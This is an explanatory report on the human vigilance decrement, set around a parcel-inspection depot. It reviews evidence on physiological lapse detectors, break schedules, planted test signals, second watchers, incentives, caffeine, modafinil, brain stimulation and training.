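Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe have a larger decrement than those with damage elsewhere, which suggests that these regions help to sustain attention and are not just active during it. But Langner and Eickhoff included tasks that lasted little more than ten seconds, so their map does not specifically show what fails after half an hour. Many of the same regions are also involved in other kinds of attention.

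The locus coeruleus, the cluster of brainstem neurons at the center of adaptive gain theory, sends norepinephrine to most of this network. It is too small and deep for any workplace sensor to record, so researchers measure its activity indirectly through pupil size, which partly follows that activity when the light is steady.

### Pupils, eyelids, gaze and heartbeat

A camera can measure the pupil's resting size and how much it widens after an event. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) had 28 students watch four striped patches for 30 minutes. The patches turned in steps, twice a second, and the students had to detect when one briefly fell out of step with the others. Detection and pupil widening both declined over the session. Performance and pupil widening also declined in a second experiment, which used a version of the psychomotor vigilance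 task (PVT). Resting size had no consistent relationship with performance in either experiment.

Earlier studies disagree about whether poor performance accompanies large or small resting pupils. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, offer one explanation. In experiments by Unsworth and colleagues, people had small pupils when their minds wandered and large ones when their surroundings distracted them. In both states, they responded slowly and their pupils widened less after events. An alarm triggered only by small pupils would therefore miss distracted people.

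The pupil is also an imperfect measure of the locus coeruleus. Martin and colleagues question whether the pupil's resting size and its response to events correspond to the two firing patterns of the locus coeruleus. *A review of visual sustained attention* (Huang et al., 2023) lists other chemical systems that regulate arousal, including those that use acetylcholine, serotonin and histamine. *Pupil Trend Reflects Suboptimal Alertness Maintenance over 10 s* (Yamashita, Terashima et al., 2024) examined whether slower changes in the pupil are a better guide to alertness from one trial to the next. At the depot, any pupil measure would have to account for light and dark parcels, because pupils respond mainly to light.

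Eyelid closure is a more useful sign when the problem is sleepiness. In *Extended wakefulness*, people who had been awake for a long time were more likely to have their eyes closed in the seconds before a lapse. In rested people, closures were more likely only as the stimulus appeared, probably because they blinked. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of severely sleep-deprived drivers in which long eyelid closures accompanied drifting out of the lane. An eyelid camera could therefore help detect sleepiness in a watcher at 04:00, but it might be useless for detecting boredom at 10:00.

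Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that the speed and size of eye movements change with vigilance. A simpler use of gaze is to detect when a watcher is looking away from the belt and so will not see a bulge. Looking at the belt does not prove attention, though, because people can look straight at a parcel while thinking about something else.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Researchers generally expect it to rise as people become less aroused, but in a simulated driving experiment that Bosch and colleagues describe, it changed mainly with how demanding the drive was. It can also register changes slowly. Bosch and colleagues calculated it over ten-minute periods, in which a lapse of a few seconds would hardly show. A newer method that uses a sliding window has followed changes in reaction-time performance in nearly real time.

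### Short swings in attention

Attention also rises and falls within minutes. To measure these swings, Michael Esterman and colleagues developed a task in which photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another. As *Hyperfocus* explains, each fade takes 800 milliseconds, and people press a key for cities but not for mountains. The researchers track how far each response time is from the person's average. They call periods of steady responding "in the zone" and periods of erratic responding "out of the zone".

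People make more errors when their responses are erratic. *Learned saccade readiness varies with fluctuations in sustained attention* found this both for missed cities and for mistaken presses for mountains. According to Esterman and Rothlein, these fluctuations in attention are largely independent of the vigilance decrement. A watcher can therefore have a bad minute early in a watch and a good one near the end, and a sensor that detects only slow drift would miss both.

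Brain activity during these swings is hard to interpret. Momentary lapses tend to come with less activity in attention regions and more in the default mode network, a set of regions linked to inward thought. But over longer periods, attention regions tend to be more active when responses are erratic, perhaps because the person is working less efficiently.

Measuring response times requires no special sensor, but the method needs frequent responses. The depot's watcher makes only about 28 reports an hour, too few to show how attention changes from minute to minute.

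### Telling the decrement from mind-wandering

Jin, Borst and van Vugt (2020), in *Distinguishing vigilance decrement and low task demands from mind‐wandering*, used machine learning to test whether the decrement and mind-wandering look the same in alpha waves. Thirty people saw panels of shapes for four seconds each and either counted one kind of shape or just looked. After each block of about three minutes, they rated how focused they had been.

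The researchers trained three classifiers, programs that learn to sort recordings into categories. One separated the first half of the session from the second, which the researchers treated as high and low vigilance. Another separated counting from looking, and the third separated reports of focus from reports of mind-wandering. All three did better than chance on people whose recordings they had not trained on. Adjusted for the amount of data, the chance level was 50.77 percent accuracy for the first two classifiers and 52.14 percent for the third, so a classifier could beat chance and still be wrong almost half the time.

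The researchers then tested the classifiers on the same people's reports of mind-wandering during a SART. Only the classifier trained on such reports beat chance, and it often missed mind-wandering because it was biased toward labeling people as focused.

Jin and colleagues concluded that low vigilance and mind-wandering are different states, but their experiment is weak evidence about the decrement because performance did not decline. Participants felt less focused in the second half but were just as accurate and responded slightly faster. The "vigilance" classifier had learned to recognize late recordings, which might differ from early ones simply because the contact between electrodes and skin had changed.

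### Why dead-man pedals fail

Railways have long used a simpler kind of detector. The driver must keep operating a dead-man pedal or handle or, with related devices, respond to a regular prompt. If the driver fails to do so, the system can give a warning or stop the train.

These devices can catch a driver who has collapsed, but they are poor at detecting inattention. Bosch and colleagues explain that the response becomes automatic with practice. A driver can keep making it while paying little attention to the track, much as people on the SART keep pressing for digit after digit. More frequent prompts would only give the driver more practice. A planted signal is a better test because the watcher has to examine the display to find it.

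### From a simulator to real trains

Bosch and colleagues tested whether body sensors could do better. Fourteen professional drivers used a simulator, and six others drove a real train on a track closed to other traffic. Each drove for 15 minutes, did a tiring memory task with spoken numbers for an hour, and then drove for another 15 minutes. They sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange target beside the track. The table shows the averages for the two drives.

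| Measure | Expected change with fatigue | Simulator | Real train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 9) | Up | 3.2 to 5.5 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Heart-rate variability (standardized) | Up | −0.35 to 0.32 | −0.31 to 0.32 |
| Breathing rate (standardized) | Down | 0.09 to −0.08 | 0.13 to −0.11 |
| Frontal theta power | Up | 5.9 to 5.8 | 6.8 to 5.4 |
| Parietal alpha power | Up | 5.1 to 5.0 | 2.5 to 2.4 |
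| Blink duration (standardized) | Up | No change | No change |
| Time to sound the horn | Up | 4.5 to 3.7 s | 11.7 to 3.5 s |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The real train had only five or six drivers, too few for a difference to reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons, even if every driver had changed in the same direction.

The researchers consider heart-rate variability and breathing the most promising measures, because both changed as expected in both settings. But every driver did the tiring task, so there was no comparison group. Drivers may simply have relaxed as they got used to the sensors and the route. They also responded to the targets faster on the second drive, probably through practice, and in the simulator they missed about as many dead-man prompts as before. The study therefore cannot show whether either measure predicts missed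 signals. The memory task may also have caused active fatigue rather than the passive fatigue of monitoring an automated train.

The practical problems were clearer. Vibration broke USB connections, and several sensors running at once overloaded the Bluetooth link. On the real train, the researchers obtained blink data from only three of the six drivers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it divides a watch into short windows, 5 percent of which contain a lapse. It sounds an alarm in 90 percent of the windows with a lapse (its sensitivity, which here does not mean d′) and stays silent in 90 percent of the windows without one (its specificity). About 68 percent of its alarms would then be false.

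In 1,000 windows, there are 50 lapses and the detector catches 45. It also sounds 95 false alarms in the other 950 windows. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, or 32 percent. In general, if p is the share of windows with a lapse,

Share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The detector has the same difficulty with rare lapses that the watcher has with rare parcels. Its d′ is about 2.6, close to the watcher's 2.5. Its maker can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold. If the standard bell-curve model holds and false alarms drop to 1 percent of lapse-free windows, about 76 percent of alarms will be correct, but the detector will catch only 59 percent of lapses.

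With the original threshold and ten-second windows, the depot's watcher would get about 50 alarms an hour, 16 of them correct. Only one window in 60 contains a bad parcel, so a correct alarm would coincide with a bad parcel about once every four hours. An alarm might also make the watcher more alert for the next few parcels, but someone who hears 34 false alarms an hour may soon ignore every alarm.

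Many misses would also occur without a lapse. The watcher in the running example misses 23 percent of signals while paying attention. If lapses also keep the watcher from taking in 5 percent of events, the miss rate rises to about 27 percent, and fewer than one in five misses happen during a lapse. A lapse detector could not prevent the other misses, though a better view of the bulge could prevent some of them.

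### What a buyer should demand

A seller should first show results from people whose data was not used to build the detector. Otherwise, the detector may have learned the quirks of particular brains or faces. If each new user needs a calibration session, the test should include one. The people tested should also be similar in age and working hours to the staff who will be monitored.

The test should also take place at the belt, during ordinary shifts. Hamann and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from simple laboratory tasks apply to real settings. The seller should count time when a sensor fails as time without protection, instead of leaving it out of the results. Comfort matters too, since a watcher may take off an irritating headset. The train drivers found the eye-tracking glasses the least comfortable of their sensors.

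Most importantly, the seller of a detector should compare its alarms with the signals that operators missed. A detector that only distinguishes early from late in a watch provides no more information than a clock, so the buyer should ask whether it predicts misses better than time on task alone. If it doesn't, the buyer could schedule breaks by the clock and save the money.

This comparison takes about 36 hours to collect 50 misses, because at a hit rate of 77 percent the watcher misses about 1.4 parcels an hour. If the detector gave a warning before 45 of them, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. Planting a few extra parcels would speed up the test. The seller should also report alarms per hour, because a device that sounded constantly would give a warning before every miss.

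Finally, the depot should test whether the alarm helps by recording from the sensors on every shift but switching the alarm on for a random half of shifts. If watchers miss just as many planted parcels with the alarm on as with it off, the depot has no reason to buy it, however well it detects lapses.

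## Changing the schedule and the task

Even if the depot can't tell when a watcher has stopped paying attention, it can change the job so that lapses happen less often or do less harm. Norman Mackworth tried several changes with his clock test. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch and feedback on results each reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A supervisor who wants fewer misses should therefore change something about the work, or explain the consequences of a miss, instead of just asking for more concentration.

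### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's observers recovered when they rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches. If two people at the depot took turns this way and did as well as his observers, they would catch about 85 percent of bad parcels throughout, rather than only 75 percent after the first half-hour. They would miss about one fewer bad parcel in a two-hour watch. The depot would need a second trained person, who could do other work between turns.

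The other work should differ from watching. In Helton and Russell's experiments, people who watched for letters during the interruption recovered less than people who rested, so loading a van is probably a better choice than checking address labels. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall give air traffic control as an example of a job whose rotation schedules follow vigilance research, but their source is a classification of vigilance tasks, not a trial of schedules.

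Shorter breaks can also help. In 1958 Jenkins had people watch a Mackworth clock and press a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. The same schedule at the depot would take six minutes an hour, during which 60 parcels would pass. If nobody watched them, the depot would lose about half a hit an hour, nearly as much as it would gain by preventing a ten-point fall in detection. The belt has to stop during breaks, or someone else has to watch it.

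Longer breaks seem to restore performance more. McCormack interrupted a watch after 40 minutes and found that response times improved more after a longer interruption. People should also know when the break will end. Helton and Russell suggest that rest has failed to help in some experiments because people did not know this and had to stay alert for the task to resume.

At least half of the decline usually occurs in the first 15 minutes, so a first break after an hour comes too late to prevent most of it. A break after 15 or 20 minutes is a better starting point.

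### Whether a few seconds are enough

Ariga and Lleras made a stronger claim in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011). They proposed that a goal fades from the mind when it stays active for too long, and that briefly switching to another goal refreshes it. Participants memorized digits and then did a visual vigil. Performance fell steeply in those who recalled the digits only at the end. The University of Illinois reports that it did not fall in those who responded to the digits twice during the vigil.

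Brief task switches may not be a reliable remedy. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, found no benefit from them among 498 people. The performance of those who switched tasks declined as much as that of the comparison groups, and they reported just as many unrelated thoughts. The statistical analysis favored the conclusion that switching made no difference, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

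A longer switch had mixed results. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki tested 45 students on the SART. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different mental task for three minutes, and the rest carried on. Accuracy clearly fell only in the group that carried on, but mind-wandering increased in all three.

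With only 13 to 17 people in each group, these results are imprecise. The benefit of switching tasks may also not apply to the depot. The students who switched became more careful before responding, which helps on the SART because most errors are hasty presses, but could lead to more misses at the belt.

### How long recovery lasts

In their 2015 experiments, Helton and Russell measured recovery for less than two minutes after the break, so their results can't show whether it lasted. In the SART experiment, the students did about 11 more minutes of the task after the interruption, and the researchers averaged their accuracy over that period. Mackworth's result is the most useful for scheduling because his observers did well for another half-hour after their break. But they had rested for half an hour, so the benefit of a three-minute break may not last as long.

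The depot can measure how long a break helps by pooling many watches and comparing detection in the last ten minutes before a break with detection in each ten-minute block after it. If detection improves in the first block but is back to its pre-break level by the third, the next break should come after about 20 minutes.

### The European limit on X-ray screening

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires airports in the European Union to give screeners breaks from X-ray images. People who screen cabin baggage normally may not review images for more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The same limit applies to screeners of hold baggage and cargo, but only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners can do other work during the ten minutes, and many move to another position, such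 as searching bags by hand.

The limit still appears to be in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amend other parts of the 2015 regulation but do not change the limit.

The scientific basis for choosing 20 minutes is unclear. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suggests it probably comes from laboratory vigils. To test the 20-minute figure, she and her colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour in a laboratory. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. The breaks made no clear difference to hits or false alarms, but the group without breaks reported more distress.

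This doesn't show that the depot's watchers can do without breaks, because the screeners had to answer for every image, could work at their own pace, and saw a threat in at least one image in eight. Rotation also takes more time where screeners work in a separate room, since they have to walk to and from the checkpoint. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023), the newsletter of a Swiss center for airport security research, suggests allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes in such rooms if screeners may stop early.

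### Feedback on results

Feedback can correct a watcher's idea of what a signal looks like and make the work feel less pointless. Mackworth could provide it because he knew when every double jump occurred. Depot staff know the correct answer only for parcels that someone has checked, and those are mostly the ones the watcher stopped.

This makes the feedback lopsided. At the start of a watch, the watcher in the running example makes about 24 false alarms and 4.6 hits an hour. If the depot checks every stopped parcel and reports the result, roughly five of every six messages will report a false alarm. The 1.4 bad parcels the watcher misses each hour will produce no message. The watcher may reasonably conclude that the depot wants fewer reports.

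Checking a sample of the parcels that the watcher passed would give some feedback on misses, but only about one in 400 of those parcels is bad, so finding each miss would take about 400 checks on average. Planting known bad parcels gives this feedback with less work.

### Planted signals

Airports add artificial signals with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Buser reports that airports typically do this to 1 to 4 percent of images. The software makes threats appear more often and records whether screeners catch them.

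If the depot adds 12 bad parcels an hour to the 6 real ones, signal probability rises from 1 percent to 2.9 percent. For a watcher with a d′ of 2.5, the formula for the best criterion then gives a value about 0.44 lower, provided misses and false alarms are each as harmful as before. That drop would be enough to undo a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The watcher would catch about 0.8 more of the real bad parcels each hour and wrongly stop about 15 more good ones. In practice the shift might be smaller, because people don't always adjust by the full amount.

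This works only if the watcher finds the planted signals realistic. Buser cites research by Riz à Porta and colleagues in which a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners could learn to recognize the insertion instead of the weapon. Screeners who can do this have no reason to become more willing to report real threats, and their scores will be misleadingly high.

Buser checked the scores against 1,194 covert tests at one airport, in which testers carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected images were more likely to catch the real items, but they caught projected images more often than real ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

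Comparing screeners fairly takes many planted signals. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to roughly separate stronger performers from weaker ones. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser recommends a reliability of at least 0.8, which would take about 170 signals. If the depot's parcels were as informative as these images, a watcher who saw 12 planted parcels an hour would need about 14 hours to see that many.

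Planted signals also become less useful over time. In the four years of data Buser analyzed, hit rates on the projected images rose and screeners' scores became more alike. By the last six months, the scores needed 205 images instead of 92 to reach a reliability of 0.7. She recommends replacing some of the images regularly, such as 10 percent a year. The depot should also vary its test parcels, and it must have a way to retrieve any that the watcher misses.

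### Bursts of frequent signals

Another approach is to give watchers a short session with many signals and full feedback just before or during a watch. This should make them more willing to report signals, without planting signals all day. They would then return to the real task without immediate feedback, because they would quickly learn from it that signals are rare.

Buser's laboratory experiment suggests why just announcing a higher signal rate would not be enough. She told screeners whether threats would appear in an eighth or half of the images, but they did not fully adjust their criterion until the second 20 minutes, after which it stayed about the same.

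The effect of a burst would probably fade similarly as the watcher got used to the real rate again. The depot might need a new burst at every break, and each would take time away from the belt. If the practice parcels are too easy, the watcher will also learn to expect obvious bulges. The depot should judge the method by how many bad parcels watchers catch half an hour later, because good performance during the burst is weak evidence of how they will do on the real watch.

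### Cues that a signal is likely

In a 2012 experiment, Helton and Russell found that content-free cues, sounds that merely remind the watcher to pay attention, did not reduce the decline. A cue that carries information could help, because the watcher could relax between cues and concentrate when a signal was likely.

A scanner that flags 90 percent of bad parcels and 5 percent of good ones would correctly flag 5.4 parcels an hour and wrongly flag about 30. Among flagged parcels, there would be about 5.5 good ones for every bad one, compared with the usual 99, so the watcher would have good reason to look closely at them. But a watcher who stopped every flagged parcel would make more false alarms than before, and one who grew tired of false flags might ignore all flags.

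The odds against an unflagged parcel being bad are about 940 to 1, so the watcher has good reason to hardly look at unflagged parcels. The 0.6 bad parcels an hour that the scanner misses would then probably get through. To find out whether this is happening, the depot has to plant bad parcels that the scanner does not flag.

### Visibility, pace and extra activity

Better lighting or another change that makes bulges more visible would reduce both misses and false alarms. The depot would pay for most of it once, and the benefit would not wear off as the benefit of a break does. But the designer may highlight only the expected problem. For example, side lighting that makes bulges stand out may leave a crushed corner in shadow.

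Self-pacing lets the watcher decide how long to look. On a belt that sets the pace, a watcher whose attention lapses for a few seconds can miss a parcel completely, but with self-pacing the parcel is still there after the lapse. The depot could install a button that pauses the belt. Pausing it for four seconds for each of 30 parcels an hour would take two minutes, or about 3 percent of the belt's capacity.

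People who control the pace may also hurry. Buser describes a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues in which screeners worked four one-hour blocks. By the fourth hour they responded faster, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Watchers under pressure to clear a queue may never use the button, so the depot should not judge them by parcels per hour.

Adding a second duty during the watch is less promising, except perhaps for a night watcher who is struggling to stay awake. Jenkins's participants had to respond to flashing lights throughout the watch, but the performance of those without breaks still declined. The depot should generally schedule other work between watches rather than during them.

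### A second watcher

If one watcher catches 70 percent of signals, two independent watchers will catch 91 percent. The first misses 30 percent, the second misses 30 percent of those, and 9 percent get past both. This assumes the depot stops a parcel whenever either watcher reports it.

Part of the gain comes from stopping more parcels. If each watcher independently stops 4 percent of good parcels, the pair will stop nearly 8 percent, or about 47 an hour instead of 24. A single watcher who was less cautious and made the same 47 false alarms would catch about 80 percent of bad parcels. The second person therefore adds about 11 percentage points beyond what one watcher could achieve by being less cautious.

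Watchers are rarely independent, because the same signals are hard for everyone. In an X-ray image, for example, other objects can hide a weapon from both screeners. Suppose half of the bad parcels are obvious and each watcher catches 95 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 45 percent. Each watcher's overall rate is still 70 percent, but together they catch 85 percent instead of the 91 percent they would catch if their misses were independent. Two people who have been awake since morning may also lapse more often at the same hours.

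Sharing responsibility can reduce the gain further, because people often put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job. Psychologists call this social loafing. If each watcher's detection fell by ten percentage points for both kinds of parcel, the pair would catch 78 percent, eight points more than one watcher working alone.

In aviation, extra crew members do not guarantee that someone will notice a problem. Sharpe and Tyndall cite a National Transportation Safety Board estimate that vigilance failures contribute to about 20 percent of aviation incidents, even with several crew members present. The estimate doesn't measure how much a second person helps, because it leaves out flights on which nothing went wrong.

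The depot can make two watchers more independent by giving them different views of the parcel and hiding each one's answers from the other. Scoring each person separately on planted parcels should also discourage them from leaving the work to their colleague.

### What to try first

The depot should change one thing at a time, starting with measures that are cheap or improve detection without adding false alarms:

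1. Plant a few realistic bad parcels to measure current performance. Without this baseline, the depot can't tell whether anything else has worked.
2. Make bad parcels easier to see, and put the size limit on display.
3. Tell watchers how many false alarms a miss is worth, and give feedback on planted parcels as well as on the ones they stop.
4. Schedule a break or a different job after about 20 minutes, with a fixed return time. Lengthen the watch only if the records show no early decline.
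5. Let watchers hold the belt briefly when they are unsure.
6. If they are still too cautious, plant more parcels or try short bursts of frequent signals.
7. Add a scanner that flags likely bad parcels only after testing what watchers do with the ones it overlooks.
8. Pay for a second, independent watcher where a miss would be serious enough to justify the extra wages and false alarms.

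## Rewards, stimulants, brain stimulation and training

The depot can also try to improve the watcher's performance with a bonus, coffee, electrical brain stimulation or training, or choose a more suitable person. Any of these might raise detection throughout the watch, slow its decline, or both. Raising detection throughout helps at least as much as slowing the decline. In a two-hour watch with 12 bad parcels, preventing the whole decline would prevent about one miss, and raising detection by ten percentage points throughout would prevent slightly more.

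### Money

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of paying people. Participants did the group's task with fading photographs, pressing a key for cities but not for mountains, which made up 10 percent of the pictures. They began each paid task with $18. In one version, every wrong press at a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, the only penalty was for pressing at one mountain marked with a green outline, which cost the whole $18. The researchers told participants that the outlined mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after ten minutes.

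Four groups of 18 people did two tasks in a row. The table shows how fast their sensitivity (d′) changed in the first ten minutes of each task.

| First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

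The threat of a large loss prevented a clear decline in performance in all three groups that had already practiced for ten minutes. Practice alone did not prevent the decline, since performance still fell among people who did the small-loss task second. Among people without practice, the threat of a large loss prevented a clear decline in only one of the two groups.

Money also seemed to raise overall performance, but the comparisons were weaker. In the third group, d′ averaged 2.87 without money and 3.76 with the large loss. Nobody did the unpaid task twice, so practice may explain part of that gain. The researchers compared people facing small losses with unpaid people from their own 2014 study.

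Esterman and colleagues suggest that the large loss worked because the stake stayed at $18 until the end, whereas the amount left to lose in small steps kept shrinking. But the incentive to concentrate may have grown. The full task lasted 12 minutes and had about 90 mountains, so at the start each had a 1 in 90 chance of being the costly one, and a careless press cost 20 cents on average. After ten minutes only about 15 mountains remained, and the average cost had risen to $1.20. Anyone who knew roughly how long the task would last had more reason to concentrate as it went on.

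A later experiment found that a reward improved performance only briefly. In *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019) had people look for short lines among long ones for 80 minutes without a break. After an hour, the researchers offered €30 to anyone who outperformed at least 65 percent of the others in the last 20 minutes. The hit rate rose by about eight percentage points over the next ten minutes. In the final ten minutes, accuracy (A′) fell to its lowest point of the session, although people still said they were about as motivated as at the start. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which performance declines only because the task no longer seems worthwhile.

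The study had no group that continued without the offer, so it can't show how far detection would otherwise have fallen. Only 21 people's data were usable. Reading the message also interrupted the task for up to a minute, and a short pause can help by itself.

Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Not all benefits are equal*, changed the stakes every 20 events during a 35-minute task similar to the SART. Their 30 participants wrongly pressed for 33 percent of rare targets when no money was at stake. This fell to 21 percent when each error cost 20 cents, 18 percent when each success earned 20 cents, and 15 percent when both applied. People also responded about 20 milliseconds more slowly when money was at stake, so they probably improved partly by pressing less hastily. They may also have rested during the unpaid stretches, which would exaggerate the benefit of the incentives. These averages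 don't show whether the incentives slowed the decline in performance over time.

Motivating instructions slowed the decline in the two media-multitasking studies in *Inattention over time-on-task*, although Norman Mackworth had found that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The participants in those two studies had other media to turn to, while Mackworth's observers had only the clock to look at, so the instructions may mainly have kept participants away from a distraction.

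If the depot pays a bonus, it should base it on the planted parcels caught and deduct something for each good parcel stopped. Otherwise, the watcher will earn most by stopping everything. To imitate the large loss, the depot could make one planted parcel in each watch worth a large bonus and reveal which one only afterward. It is unknown whether this would work for an hour.

### Caffeine

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleepiness. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* reports that doses of 32 to 256 milligrams (a cup of coffee has roughly 100) improved detection and sped up responses in vigils lasting several hours. In one experiment it describes, 200 milligrams produced both benefits in 24 rested young men over two hours of testing.

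Regular coffee drinkers who abstain before an experiment may do badly on a placebo because of withdrawal, which makes caffeine look more helpful than it is. Sanchis, Blasco and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of caffeine intake and exercise intensity on executive and arousal vigilance*, largely avoided this problem by testing 24 men who consumed very little caffeine. They also included sessions with no capsule. The dose was 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about 370 milligrams for the average participant.

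The men did the ANTI-Vea, the composite arrow task, while cycling. With caffeine they stopped the running counter in 402 milliseconds on average, compared with 416 with the placebo or no capsule. Caffeine therefore improved arousal vigilance, but did not clearly change how it changed over time. It also had no clear effect on how well the men detected out-of-line arrows, which tests executive vigilance, the kind the parcel watch mainly requires. Exercise may already have made the men so alert that caffeine could add little, so a watcher sitting at a belt might benefit more.

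Caffeine has better support as a remedy for lost sleep. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, pooled placebo-controlled trials in military settings. Doses ranged from a single 200-milligram capsule to 800 milligrams a day in chewing gum. Caffeine improved vigilance and response performance by 0.73 standard deviations, which would put the average person on caffeine ahead of about 77 percent of those on placebo.

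That figure is less certain than its narrow margin of error (0.50 to 0.96) suggests. The analysis counted several results from the same people separately. Two of its seven trials may also have tested the same men, since each had 20 men with the same average age and used the same four dosing times. Nearly all the participants were male, and the researchers rated only one trial as having a low risk of bias.

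Caffeine is a poor way to compensate for a bad roster. According to the review *Sleep deprivation*, its benefit can disappear after more than three nights of short sleep, and people may then become sleepier and less attentive than those on placebo. Caffeine has a half-life of five or six hours, so if a night watcher takes 300 milligrams at midnight, about 100 to 120 milligrams will remain at 08:00, when the watcher needs to sleep.

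### Modafinil

Modafinil promotes wakefulness, and doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) compared the drug with caffeine in 32 Dutch air force staff. On separate nights, after about 17 hours awake, they took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo just after midnight.

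Caffeine and modafinil both improved scores on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) within two hours. In a harder test, people steered a dot while watching for a hexagon among squares and diamonds, and both drugs reduced misses at 06:00 and 08:00. By 08:00, people on modafinil did better on the PVT and felt less sleepy than people on caffeine. The researchers recorded no adverse events.

Although the researchers concluded that participants had not worked out which drug they were taking, participants guessed correctly on 54 of 94 nights, when chance alone would give about 31. Expectation may therefore explain some of the benefit, although participants may also have guessed correctly because they noticed the drug working.

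Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*) told 11 student pilots that the placebo was slow-release caffeine, to control for expectation. Two 200-milligram doses of modafinil, taken at 20:00 and 04:00, improved PVT performance at 02:00 and 04:00. Some students consistently benefited more than others, but each took modafinil in only one trial, so the study can't show whether the same people would benefit on another night.

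The students' ratings of their own performance tracked their reaction times on placebo but not on modafinil. Earlier research had found that the drug makes people overconfident, especially in the first few hours. A watcher who feels sharp after taking it could therefore wrongly believe they are fit to continue.

Reviews disagree about modafinil in rested people. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports consistent improvements in attention, with larger gains in people who start with low scores. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that modafinil maintains vigilance much better in sleep-deprived people, but that repeated doses do not prevent decline over a long period without sleep. It also cites a recent review that found no cognitive benefit. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* lists side effects including headache, nausea, palpitations, insomnia and severe skin reactions.

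Several air forces allow modafinil for tired pilots who must continue a mission. A depot can send a tired watcher home, so it has no comparable reason to use the drug. Most of the overnight studies used short tests repeated over many hours. They show that stimulants improve performance at a given hour, but not whether they reduce the decline in performance during a one-hour watch.

### Brain stimulation

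Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamperes, between electrodes on the scalp. The current may make brain cells slightly more or less likely to fire, but it does not make them fire directly. Standard devices use two large electrodes, while high-definition versions surround a central electrode with several others to confine the current to a smaller area. As a control, researchers usually run the current just long enough to cause the same tingling as real stimulation.

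*Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation* describes two encouraging early experiments with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). In a 2014 experiment by Nelson and colleagues, tDCS improved both hit and false alarm rates throughout a 40-minute air traffic control task. In the other, by McIntire and colleagues, it prevented vigilance from declining in sleep-deprived people. But in the paper's own experiment, neither tDCS nor exercise affected performance on the Mackworth clock.

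A 2025 review by Hemmerich and colleagues lists eight studies in which tDCS had no effect on detecting rare signals and about as many that found some benefit. The studies that found a benefit stimulated different brain areas and reported improvements in different measures, including hits, sensitivity and lapses. With so many combinations of area and measure, some would seem to work by chance.

Earlier experiments had found that high-definition tDCS over the right parietal cortex, toward the back of the head, reduced the decline in the triple-task ANTI-Vea. Hemmerich and colleagues used the same stimulation with the single and dual tasks in 2024 and found no benefit. They concluded that stimulation helps only when the task is demanding, which they had not predicted. All the evidence for a benefit in the triple task came from the earlier experiments, so it still needs to be replicated. The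 null result isn't conclusive either, because with about 30 people in each group, the new experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

Stimulation might also improve overall performance without changing how quickly it declines. *Targeted non-invasive brain stimulation boosts attention and modulates contralesional brain networks* found this pattern in people who had had strokes on the right side of the brain. None of this evidence justifies using brain stimulation on the depot's watchers.

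### Practice, meditation and video games

Practice on the job itself is the safest kind of training. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1961 symposium report that practice from one day to the next increased hits and reduced false alarms. Broadbent pointed out that people had therefore become better at telling signals from non-signals. Practice may do less to slow the decline over time, since Esterman's small-loss group still declined after practice.

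The gains may also be limited to the kind of damage practiced, so a watcher trained to spot bulges may be no better at noticing crushed corners. To test whether the training transfers, the depot would have to compare trained and untrained watchers on a kind of damage that neither group had practiced finding.

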